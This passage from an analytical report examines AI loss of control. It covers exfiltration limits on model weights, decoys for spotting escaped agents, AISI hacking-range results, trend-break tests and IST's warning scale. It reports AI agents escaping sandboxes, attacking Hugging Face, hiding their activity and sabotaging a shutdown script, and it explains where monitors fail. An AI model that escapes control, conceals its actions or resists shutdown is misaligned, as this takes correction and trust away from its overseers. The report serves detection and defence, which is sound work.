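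| Limit on outgoing traffic | 119 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 20 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 3.3 hours | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 33 hours | 11.6 days |

A limit on transfer speed gives staff more time to notice a transfer. Suppose they have a 20% chance each day of noticing an ongoing transfer. They would notice one that takes 2.8 hours about 3% of the time, and one that takes 11.6 days about 92% of the time.

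Sending a terabyte at 1 megabyte a second takes about 11.6 days, but even that might not have been enough time to stop a transfer in July 2026. OpenAI's last alert came 11.5 days after its agents regained internet access. If one of them had immediately started such a transfer, it would have finished about two hours after the alert, before responders began to stop the runs. Nothing suggests that any agent did this.

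A strict limit is practical on a research cluster, where little data needs to leave, but harder on a public service. If each user receives 50 characters of text a second, 1 megabyte a second is enough for about 20,000 users at once. A service with 20 million simultaneous users would need 1,000 megabytes a second, and at that speed a terabyte could leave in 17 minutes. The developer would then need separate limits for the machines that hold the weights. The limit also has to cover every route out of the network, and smaller models would still take less time to copy out.

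### Seeing escaped agents from outside

Once a copy is running somewhere else, other people have to notice it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose several ways to detect such copies. They focus mainly on AI agents that people use for hacking, but most of the proposals would also apply to an agent that nobody controls.

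They argue that no single method will be enough, and that even modest improvements in detection can sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an intrusion takes 30 attempts. If defenders have a 5% chance of detecting each one, independently of the others, the attacker goes undetected 21% of the time. With a 10% chance, the attacker goes undetected 4% of the time.

Decoys, such as fake servers and credentials, are the closest equivalent to the unused addresses that revealed Slammer. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys near things a self-sustaining agent would need, such as GPU clusters, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. An AI company could also plant files that look like model weights and raise an alert when anything opens them.

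Palisade already runs a decoy server designed to distinguish AI agents from people and simple programs. It checks how fast a visitor replies and whether the visitor follows hidden instructions that only a language model would be likely to obey. By early 2026 it had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible AI agents. Both tests confirmed three of them. This suggests such agents were rare, but the server received only a small part of the internet's traffic, and most of what it received was probably sent in search of easy targets.

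Slammer hit a watched address every few seconds because it probed thousands of random addresses. If one server in 16,000 were a decoy, an agent that looked at only 100 servers would have a 0.6% chance of hitting one. About one server in 145 would have to be a decoy to raise that chance to 50%. Running that many decoys would be impossible across the whole internet but might be affordable among exposed GPU servers, which is a good reason to concentrate them there.

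Mittelsteadt and colleagues also warn that a capable agent may recognize a decoy, that an intruder can use a badly isolated decoy to get into real systems, and that large deployments can cost millions of dollars. No one yet has a reliable way to tell an agent that has escaped human control from one that is following a criminal's orders.

Another proposal is to give legitimate agents identifiers, lasting digital credentials that show who runs an agent and what it may do. Hospitals, banks and other critical services would require them. An escaped copy might have no valid identifier, or might use its old one for something outside its permissions. If nine out of ten harmless agents carried identifiers, the pool of unidentified agents would shrink by almost 90%, and each remaining agent would be nearly ten times as likely to be dangerous.

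Agent identifiers depend on wide adoption, but companies are currently developing several incompatible systems. Attackers may steal or forge identifiers, and an agent that works through an ordinary web browser can look like a person. An identifier also can't show that an agent is behaving well, since someone may have hijacked the agent.

More monitoring would add to a workload that security teams already cannot handle. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study which found that teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and leave 67% of them unread. They therefore recommend AI triage, which Hugging Face was already using in July. In one controlled test, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were more accurate. In another exercise, an AI system halved the number of alerts that needed human review. If the average team in the first study had half as many alerts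 to review, it would still leave about a third of those unread.

An AI system that sorts alerts can also mistake an attack for harmless activity, or reduce the number of alerts but lower accuracy. An intruder may manipulate it through text they have written. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend giving such systems more independence only after they prove reliable where staff will use them.

Under the remaining proposals, organizations would share what they see. AI companies would publish alerts that name the model involved and describe its behavior, in a standard format that people and machines can read. A new international exchange would combine reports from AI developers and cloud companies, ideally in near real time. In July, such an exchange might have connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations sooner.

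It would have done so only if both companies had reported promptly, which is far from certain. Companies worry about exposing customers' data and trade secrets, and about breaking privacy or competition law. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that industry has sometimes resisted such sharing arrangements. They also expect attacks that use open models on private machines to remain hard to detect under any arrangement. An escaped copy on a privately owned server would be just as hard to detect.

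## 2026: detecting a sudden jump in AI hacking ability

An AI agent's hacking ability largely determines how strong its sandbox must be and how far it can get if it escapes. At the start of 2026, no model had completed an attack on even a small, weakly defended network that AISI had built for testing. By December, two models had broken into the institute's hardest network in every completed run. If this was a sudden jump rather than the usual progress, a sandbox that was strong enough last spring may no longer be. The headline results can't show whether the jump was sudden, because a pass-or-fail test can make steady progress look sudden.

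### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI tests models on networks called cyber ranges. A model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in a row and recover from its own failures without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from the first scouting to full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

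A newer version of Mythos Preview did better and also finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment. AISI published the results on Zero Energy, the hardest range, on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
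| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a fault cut short a twelfth) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones was an easy target because the model started with access to the network, no one defended the network, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty. Zero Energy has stronger defenses. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Zero Energy also has no weak route planted for models to find, as The Last Ones does. Its aim is to test whether a model can discover a way in by itself, according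 to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The Zero Energy results also have limits, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes most of them. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking. The range had automatic security controls but no security team, so the test could not show whether a model would escape notice. The range was also smaller than most company networks. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started with a foothold but no login details.

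That error matters less for loss of control than for crime, because a criminal has to break in from outside, while an AI agent in a developer's test is already inside the developer's network. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped by finding a previously unknown flaw in a package store they were allowed to use, a task close to what Zero Energy measures. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in that escape but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a failing score is little reassurance. However, the agents in the escape worked in large groups and shared what they found.

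### How steady progress can look like a leap

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance p of getting each one right, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then

p^32

Now suppose each generation of models fails half as often per step as the one before.

| Chance of failing a step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.1% |
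| 10% | 9 | 3% |
| 5% | 15 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 22 | 44% |
| 1.25% | 26 | 67% |

The improvement is equally large in every row, but someone who tracks only whether models finish would see no successes for two generations and then a rapid rise. With ten attempts each, the first two models would probably never finish, and the fourth would finish about four times.

The results on The Last Ones look a lot like this. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed 16. In the simple model, those averages correspond to failure rates of about 2.4% and 4.7% a step. Halving the failure rate is a big improvement, but less startling than going from no successes to three. The fit is rough. The formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish about twice in ten attempts and Mythos Preview four or five times, but both did worse, perhaps because a few steps are much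 harder than the rest.

The jump on Zero Energy is harder to explain away. In this example, a model would have to cut its failure rate about 56-fold, almost six halvings, to go from a 5% chance of finishing to 95%. OpenAI's models went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to 11 out of 11 with GPT-6 Astra. Either the newer model was far better, or the formula is wrong for this range.

The formula could well be wrong. Agents can retry a step that fails, and a network may have one obstacle that stops every attempt until a model learns to get past it, after which nearly every attempt succeeds. The 23 successes are therefore strong evidence that the Astra models can beat Zero Energy, but much weaker evidence that they can beat other networks, since all 23 were on that one. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

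Graded tests of the same two models provide useful further evidence. Irregular, the company whose exercises Anthropic used in its tests, ran both models on several sets of hacking tasks and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
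| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |

Most of the scores about doubled in one generation, which is a large improvement but far smaller than a jump from 0% to 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol could already do a good share of what GPT-6 Astra does. It also did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are probably not very exact. Unlike Zero Energy, the elite tasks still leave room to measure improvement in the next model.

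Pass marks also don't show further progress once models clear them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect records on Zero Energy, but the median time for a success fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost from $429 to $168. Being nearly three times faster matters a great deal to an operator trying to stop an escape.

The obvious remedy is to record how far each attempt gets and how long it takes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures how far attempts get on The Last Ones by grouping its 32 steps into nine milestones and scoring progress through them. Progress is harder to measure on a network like Zero Energy, because nobody planned the route and there is no list of steps to count.

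### Faster than which trend?

AISI also measures hacking ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. The tasks are separate exercises, so a single pass mark affects this measure less. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. The time horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

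Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The 4.7-month figure seems fairly solid. Leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results on software tasks imply 4.2. The size of the later excess is much less certain. The longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per task. The results therefore place it above the trend but give almost no indication of how far above.

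British officials describe the change in different ways. The NCSC titled its response to Zero Energy *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI has called the spring results "jumps", but it also saw GPT-5.5 as part of a broader trend in which hacking skill is a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

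These descriptions are compatible, because hacking ability can rise through general progress and still rise faster than it used to. On the evidence so far, it probably did rise faster in 2026 than the earlier trend, though the pass-or-fail results make the rise look more sudden than it was. The main evidence is the time horizons and Irregular's scores. The move from The Last Ones to Zero Energy is weaker evidence, because AISI cannot say precisely how much harder the second range is.

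### The cumulative-sum test

A watcher who receives one result at a time needs a rule for deciding when a few good scores amount to a break in the trend. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output, is a standard choice. For each result, the watcher takes the excess over the trend, subtracts a fixed allowance for ordinary luck, and adds the remainder to a running sum:

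new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + excess − allowance)

An alarm goes off when the sum passes a limit. The sum never falls below zero, so a long run of disappointing models cannot build up a deficit that hides a later jump.

In this invented example, the allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 3. One unit is one standard deviation, the usual scatter of results around the trend.

| Result | Excess over trend | Excess minus allowance | Running sum |
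|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.3 (alarm) |

None of the five results is remarkable alone. Even the largest excess, 1.8, would occur by chance about once in 28 results. A rule that required a single excess above 3 would have missed the change, but the running sum detects it because three fairly high results came in a row.

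The limit sets the trade between early detection and false alarms. These figures assume that the scatter follows a normal distribution and that each result is independent of the others:

| Limit | Average number of results before a false alarm | Average number needed to detect a rise of 1.6 | Alarm in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1.6 | Third result |
| 2 | 39 | 2.5 | Fifth result |
| 3 | 118 | 3.4 | Fifth result |
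| 5 | About 930 | 5.2 | Not yet |

If a new result arrives every month, a limit of 3 gives a false alarm about once in ten years and takes three or four months to detect the rise. A limit of 1 roughly halves the wait but gives a false alarm about once a year. Watching more tests also increases false alarms, so someone who applies a limit of 3 to ten unrelated benchmarks will get one about once a year.

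One false alarm a year seems acceptable here because the sensible response to an alarm, rechecking the sandboxes and monitors, takes little effort. By the rule for when to act, such an easy response justifies a sensitive alarm. The alarm threshold should be higher if an alarm would delay a release by months.

The test depends on the watcher fixing the trend beforehand. Refitting the trend after each new model shrinks the excess, because a surprisingly high result raises the trend it is compared with. In AISI's estimates, for example, progress that exactly matches the 4.7-month trend has no excess against that trend, but it would show a growing excess against the eight-month trend and eventually trigger an alarm.

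An alarm also doesn't show whether the change is an isolated break or a faster trend, as AISI asked, since either would push the sum over the limit. Telling them apart takes several more results: after a one-time jump the excesses stay at about the same height, as in the example, while under a faster trend they keep growing. If a model gets nearly everything right, as Mythos Preview did, the watcher can only enter a minimum for its excess, so the alarm may come late.

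### What capability indexes show

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so models pass them at different times and the index rises more smoothly than any one of them. But an index can dilute a jump in a single skill. If the index were a simple average of 20 tests, a 40-point gain on the one hacking test would raise it by two points.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes one of these indexes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on it with a score of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than the "pre-Astra trend" for reasoning models would have predicted. The pre-Astra trend is the right baseline because including Astra's scores could raise the trend and hide the excess.

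METR used the same index to estimate that Anthropic has advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If that estimate is right, the general trend has broken too, at least at Anthropic. METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the speed-up comes from AI's own contribution to research, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

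Developers report their own measurements in the safety documents published with new models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, dated November 17, rates both versions of the model "Critical" for hacking, the top level of the company's scale. This is another pass mark, so it shows that the models crossed a threshold but not how quickly they approached it.

Google DeepMind reached a less alarming conclusion in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some parts of the research but people remain involved.

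A few weeks later, the head of the company, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. He told the Financial Times in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that he stopped short of claiming the process runs by itself.

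Part of the conflict may come from the words "end-to-end". Suppose programming takes up 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it three times as fast. The whole project then takes 80% as long, which makes it 25% faster. Kavukcuoglu could fairly call that a major factor, while the safety report could treat a 25% change as too small to be significant. Google also released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks, but releasing models more often is not the same as improving them faster.

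Each statement also suited its occasion, since a safety report is more reassuring if nothing has sped up and a newspaper interview is a chance to impress. Outsiders can't check either statement without data on how fast Google's models have improved. If Google published dated test scores for its internal models, anyone could run a cumulative-sum test on them.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

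All these methods cover only models that somebody has tested, and outsiders usually get access late. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, about a week before the launch, and published the results on December 1. By then OpenAI had presumably been using a version internally for a while. OpenAI had also said before the launch that Astra's early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level.

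An AI agent can escape as soon as its developer starts running it, even if it hasn't been released. The internal research model behind most of the July intrusion was not on sale, so a chart of released models would have left it out. If time horizons double every 4.7 months and developers use their models for three months before outsiders test them, the best internal model will have a time horizon about 1.6 times as long as the best model outsiders have tested. This estimate assumes steady growth, and the gap could be much larger after a sudden jump.

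The wait adds to the test's own delay. With a limit of 3 and one result a month, the test takes about three and a half months to detect the rise in the example. If every result also arrives three months after internal use begins, the alarm goes off more than six months after the first unusually capable model went into internal use.

Tests at release can also miss changes between versions of one model. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not finish Cooling Tower, but the newer one finished it in three of ten attempts. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones is weaker evidence, because a difference that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

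Developers could close most of this gap by testing each model before staff give it tools and network access, and again at intervals during training. Ten runs on Zero Energy would cost about $1,700 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, which is trivial for a company that trains such models. Building the range took AISI five months, however. The results would help outsiders only if the developer shared them promptly.

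Such tests are risky because they ask a model of unknown ability to hack with its safeguards off. OpenAI was running such a test in July when its agents escaped. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. A developer testing a new internal model should also cut off internet access, and should use machines that share no package store or credentials with the rest of the company.

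## A published warning scale for AI loss of control

Policymakers have no agreed way to judge the overall seriousness of the situation from test scores, laboratory findings and incident reports. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the think tank IST published a scale for this purpose. In August, IST placed that summer's incidents at Level 2 of 5, though the scale's wording would also allow Level 3 or 4. Most of the scale's indicators are better suited to tracking research over months than to monitoring a live system.

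The scale came out of a working group with members from leading AI companies, safety research organizations, universities and policy institutes. In April 2025, its members noted that AI developers were discussing the details of loss of control while policymakers often did not know what the term meant. They wanted to know whether any warning shots had already occurred, how to recognize them and how to explain them to outsiders. The group met privately four times between April and October 2025, and IST staff also interviewed researchers and engineers and ran two crisis exercises. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not describe any trial in which several people separately rated the same incident, which would have shown whether the wording was clear enough.

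### Seven indicators

The framework has seven indicators:

- Scheming: secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control.
- Deception: systematically creating false beliefs in people, by misstatement or omission.
- Self-preserving behavior: acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
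- Unauthorized resource acquisition: seeking access, permissions, data or human help beyond what the operators have authorized.
- Goal misgeneralization: competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but isn't the intended one.
- Model and behavior drift: gradually losing safe behavior over repeated use.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite eleven groups of observations, mostly from laboratories, as evidence that such behavior already occurs. In an experiment on self-preserving behavior, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. In a much simpler experiment on goal misgeneralization, an AI agent learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right.

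### Level 0 to Level 5

In the scale, "production" means real use as opposed to research and testing.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, Low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations; and/or indicators that appear in adversarial tests but not in real use |
| 2, Medium | Several research findings that point to the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; and/or behavior that appears in deployment but remains sporadic |
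| 3, High | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or formerly sporadic behavior that has become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, Severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
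| 5, Emergency | Fundamentally compromised controls, ineffective corrections and harm at scale; and/or a system that successfully pursues misaligned goals on its own, with effects that spread through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

The argument for a shared scale is that engineers and decision-makers need a common shorthand, like Britain's terrorism threat levels or the US military's DEFCON levels, so that they can agree on responses before a crisis. IST gave another reason in August, when it complained that commentary on the summer's incidents had been either very alarmist or too dismissive. A shared scale could help with that, but only if people who know the same facts choose the same level.

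The scale does not yet include an action for any level. In IST's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), an interview with the scale's creators, Ritika Verma describes the levels as a guide to when policymakers should pause, take stock and intervene, which makes the scale a tool for long-range warning.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge three limits. Loss of control may happen in ways nobody foresaw. By Level 4, the systems may already be in wide use. AI systems act faster than people, so at the highest levels there may be too little time to intervene after detection. The second limit follows partly from the criteria, because production incidents can't be widespread unless the systems are widely used. The third is serious for a scale that analysts apply by hand. The August rating came nine days after AISI's alert and 26 days after Hugging Face first lost data.

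### The August rating

Verma and Tkeshelashvili first used the framework in April, when they matched behavior that Anthropic had reported in Mythos Preview to five of the seven indicators but did not assign a level. The August 6 rating covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the three incidents Anthropic had found by then, and AISI's case.

IST found unauthorized resource acquisition in all the incidents. It also found goal misgeneralization in the Hugging Face attack, and deception and manipulation in AISI's case, which it considered the most concerning. It chose Level 2 because the behavior had reached real systems and the incidents all showed the same indicator.

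The best argument for rating the incidents Level 2 is that this level includes "context-specific anomalies." All the incidents happened in hacking tests, and IST noted that in each one some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. AISI also saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

But each of the three criteria for Level 3 fits at least as well. If the incidents count as production incidents, as IST's reasoning suggests, there were several, and their shared conditions and indicator look like a consistent pattern. Two cases had more than one indicator. IST also pointed out that earlier OpenAI models had given up when they met the same obstacle in the sandbox, which suggests that the behavior was becoming more sophisticated. In the interview, Verma described Level 3 as several signals converging in a serious situation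 where people can still intervene, and that also fits that summer.

The next level up is harder to rule out than it should be.

| Level 4 criterion | AISI's case | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread production incidents | No | No |
| Three or more indicators in a single case | Yes | Two, by IST's count |
| Strategic concealment | Yes | Yes, by some agents |
| Measurable harm | None found | Yes |
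| Operating outside limits and undermining safety mechanisms | Partly | Yes |

AISI's case includes strong evidence of concealment. According to AISI, when people challenged the agent's code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The count of two indicators for Hugging Face is also debatable, because hundreds of agents coordinated to get around their limits. That fits the definition of manipulation and would bring the count to three. IST knew by August 6 that the agents had collaborated, but listed it as an open question.

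### What "and/or" allows

A semicolon separates most of the Level 4 criteria, and "and/or" comes before the last one. There are at least three ways to read this:

- Any one criterion is enough. Both cases in the table are then at Level 4.
- The first four must hold together, or the fifth alone. The Hugging Face attack is then at Level 4, and AISI's case depends on whether using an anonymity network to get around GitHub's restrictions counts as undermining a safety mechanism.
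- All five must hold. Neither case is then at Level 4.

The first reading sets the threshold for Level 4 absurdly low. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss the coding assistant that deleted a database in 2025, along with an older laboratory test, and connect both to deception, self-preserving behavior and scheming. The assistant also concealed what it did and caused measurable harm. On the first reading, the scale was therefore at Level 4 before it was published, because of an incident that one user cleared up. The strictest reading sets the threshold too high, because a single system that had escaped and was disabling its monitors would not reach Level 4 until incidents were widespread.

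The criteria also mix descriptions of the state of the world ("widespread") with descriptions of one event ("three or more indicators in a single case"). A rating of the state of the world might change a few times a year, but a responder may need to change the rating of an event within minutes.

Suppose a hospital group has decided to cut off its AI agents' access to patient records at Level 3. On August 6, a manager who relied on IST's rating would have done nothing, while one who read the criteria could have cut off the agents. Whoever has to keep the service running has good reason to argue for the lower level, and that argument would delay the decision. But if meeting one criterion were enough to reach a level, the scale would stay at Level 4 almost permanently and people would stop paying attention to it.

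In the interview with Verma, IST says the jump from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. That test could replace the list. An event would reach Level 4 when operators have tried to stop the system and failed for, say, an hour. Responders can check this during an event, and it would put both the deleted database and AISI's case below Level 4. The world as a whole would need a separate scale, with a rule for lowering the level after a quiet period, which the present scale lacks.

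The scale would also need numbers in place of words like "sporadic" and "widespread". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 306 incidents on X in July, which sounds like more than sporadic misbehavior, but if people ran a billion agent sessions that month, that would be about one report per three million sessions. More incidents involving OpenAI's agents also came to light after the rating. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions agents that used an old wiki to communicate and an attempt to upload malicious software to a code repository. The scale has no threshold for how many such discoveries would turn isolated incidents into a pattern.

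### Most indicators name a disposition

A network log can show that an agent sent a file to an outside server, but not that it was scheming, because scheming also depends on what the agent was trying to do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognize this difficulty and suggest some visible signs, such as missing or inconsistent reasoning as a sign of scheming, and answers that differ between tests and real use as a sign of deception. Both signs have many harmless causes, and the second requires a comparison that is hard to make while an agent is running.

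Responders cannot rely on the model's own account of its motives. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's test in simulated form. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that checks the reasoning for malicious intent might therefore find only an honest mistake. The findings came out almost three months after the incident, and responders cannot wait that long to decide which indicator applies. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat the bad behavior itself as important evidence, even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

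The labels can also cover problems too common for an alarm to be useful. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code from AI coding assistants as goal misgeneralization, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of AI-generated files.

In AISI's case, the alert that worked was triggered by data leaving through the Tor network and didn't depend on any of these labels. No one described the agent's behavior as deception and manipulation until after staff had stopped the runs. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. Part of the remedy is to write indicators that a machine can check.

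### What a usable indicator needs

An indicator for a live event needs six parts:

- An observable: something that a person or program can record without guessing at motives.
- A data source: a log that arrives in time and that the agent cannot alter.
- A watcher: a named person or team on duty whenever agents run, with the authority to stop them.
- A threshold: the amount of the observable that triggers an alert, fixed beforehand.
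- An action: what happens when the observable crosses the threshold.
- A known false-alarm rate: how often harmless activity sets off the alert.

Organizations often buy the first two and neglect the rest. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers down to the wreck of the Titanic. When people said the hull of its submersible would fail, the company pointed to sensors that measured strain in the hull. In January 2018 its director of marine operations objected that monitoring was not enough because a hull can fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain, but nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The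 submersible made a few more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

The supplement argues that AI developers are in the same position. They have already seen worrying signs but have hardly reacted, because they have no theory for judging which signs are dangerous or how to respond. An optimist can find a harmless explanation for any one sign, and may be right most of the time.

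This argument is strong for dispositions. Nobody can say what rate of deception in a laboratory test means the next model will be dangerous, so any threshold is partly arbitrary. The argument is weaker for events, because a developer does not need a theory of intelligence to know that a test machine should not be contacting strangers. OceanGate could similarly have set a rule in advance to stop diving after any permanent change in strain until engineers had inspected the hull. The rule would have worked without a full understanding of carbon fiber, as long as the strain changed before the hull failed.

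People who agree that an event is a warning may still disagree about how to respond. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Soares calling the July attack a "warning shot" to stop making AI models smarter. It also reports that Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, expects the attack to increase pressure for more testing and better containment. A company can't settle that disagreement during an event, which is a good reason to decide on the response when it sets the warning threshold.

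### Rewriting "unauthorized resource acquisition"

This is the easiest of the seven to turn into a working alarm. The signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list for it can already be seen in logs, but someone has to write down what is normal to give words like "anomalous", "unexpected" and "unusual" a definite meaning. The following version covers only network connections in a hacking test that should have no internet access. The figures are suggestions.

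| Part | Rewritten indicator |
|---|---|
| Observable | An attempt to connect to an address that is not on the test's written list |
| Data source | Connection logs from every machine that could pass traffic to the internet, stored where agents cannot reach them |
| Watcher | An on-call security engineer, day and night, who does not work for the team running the test |
| Threshold | One attempt, whether or not it succeeds |
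| Action | Software blocks the connection and freezes the run at once; if the engineer cannot show within 30 minutes that the cause is harmless, all runs of that test stop |
| False-alarm rate | At most 1 harmless run in 1,000, measured before the test begins and again every month |

The developer needs about 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate is below the last row's limit of 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n harmless runs would be 0.999^n, which falls to about 5% when n is 3,000. The developer also needs to know what share of real cases the alarm catches. If staff plant 59 realistic escape attempts and the alarm catches them all, the developer can be equally confident that it catches at least 95% of attempts of that kind.

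At 200 runs a day, the permitted rate would mean one false alarm every five days, which one engineer can handle. That rate may be hard to reach at first, because ordinary programs often try to check for updates. Staff can add the update addresses to the list, but each added address is a possible way out, as OpenAI's package store was.

The rewritten indicator would probably have helped OpenAI. An alarm on the rebuilt package store's outgoing traffic would have gone off when the agents tried and failed to connect on July 6, 35 hours before agents got back onto the internet and more than four days before Hugging Face lost any data. An alarm on the test machines alone would have missed these attempts, because their connection to the store was permitted. At Anthropic, the first connection to a real company's website would have triggered the indicator if Anthropic or Irregular had been keeping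 the log.

An indicator based on a list of permitted addresses would not have worked at AISI without changes, because the agents there had open internet access and there was no such list. Even if there had been one, GitHub might well have been on it, and connecting to GitHub would then not have counted as a violation. AISI would have needed a second indicator for actions that change something on an outside system, such as creating an account, sending a message or uploading a file. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway would have to decrypt it to tell an upload from a download reliably. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access.

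The rest of the original indicator, such as an agent giving itself administrator rights or persuading an employee to help, would need separate alarms. Some of the other six indicators can be rewritten in the same way. For self-preserving behavior, the observable could be any change an agent makes to its shutdown script. For deception, a program could compare an agent's reports with the log and raise an alert when the agent claims to have run a test that never ran. Scheming is the hardest to rewrite, because a system that hides its goals well may look like an obedient one until it acts. Staff can watch only for actions that a hidden goal might eventually require, such as reading stored credentials or editing a log.

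## Reporting rules and crisis exercises: when governments would find out

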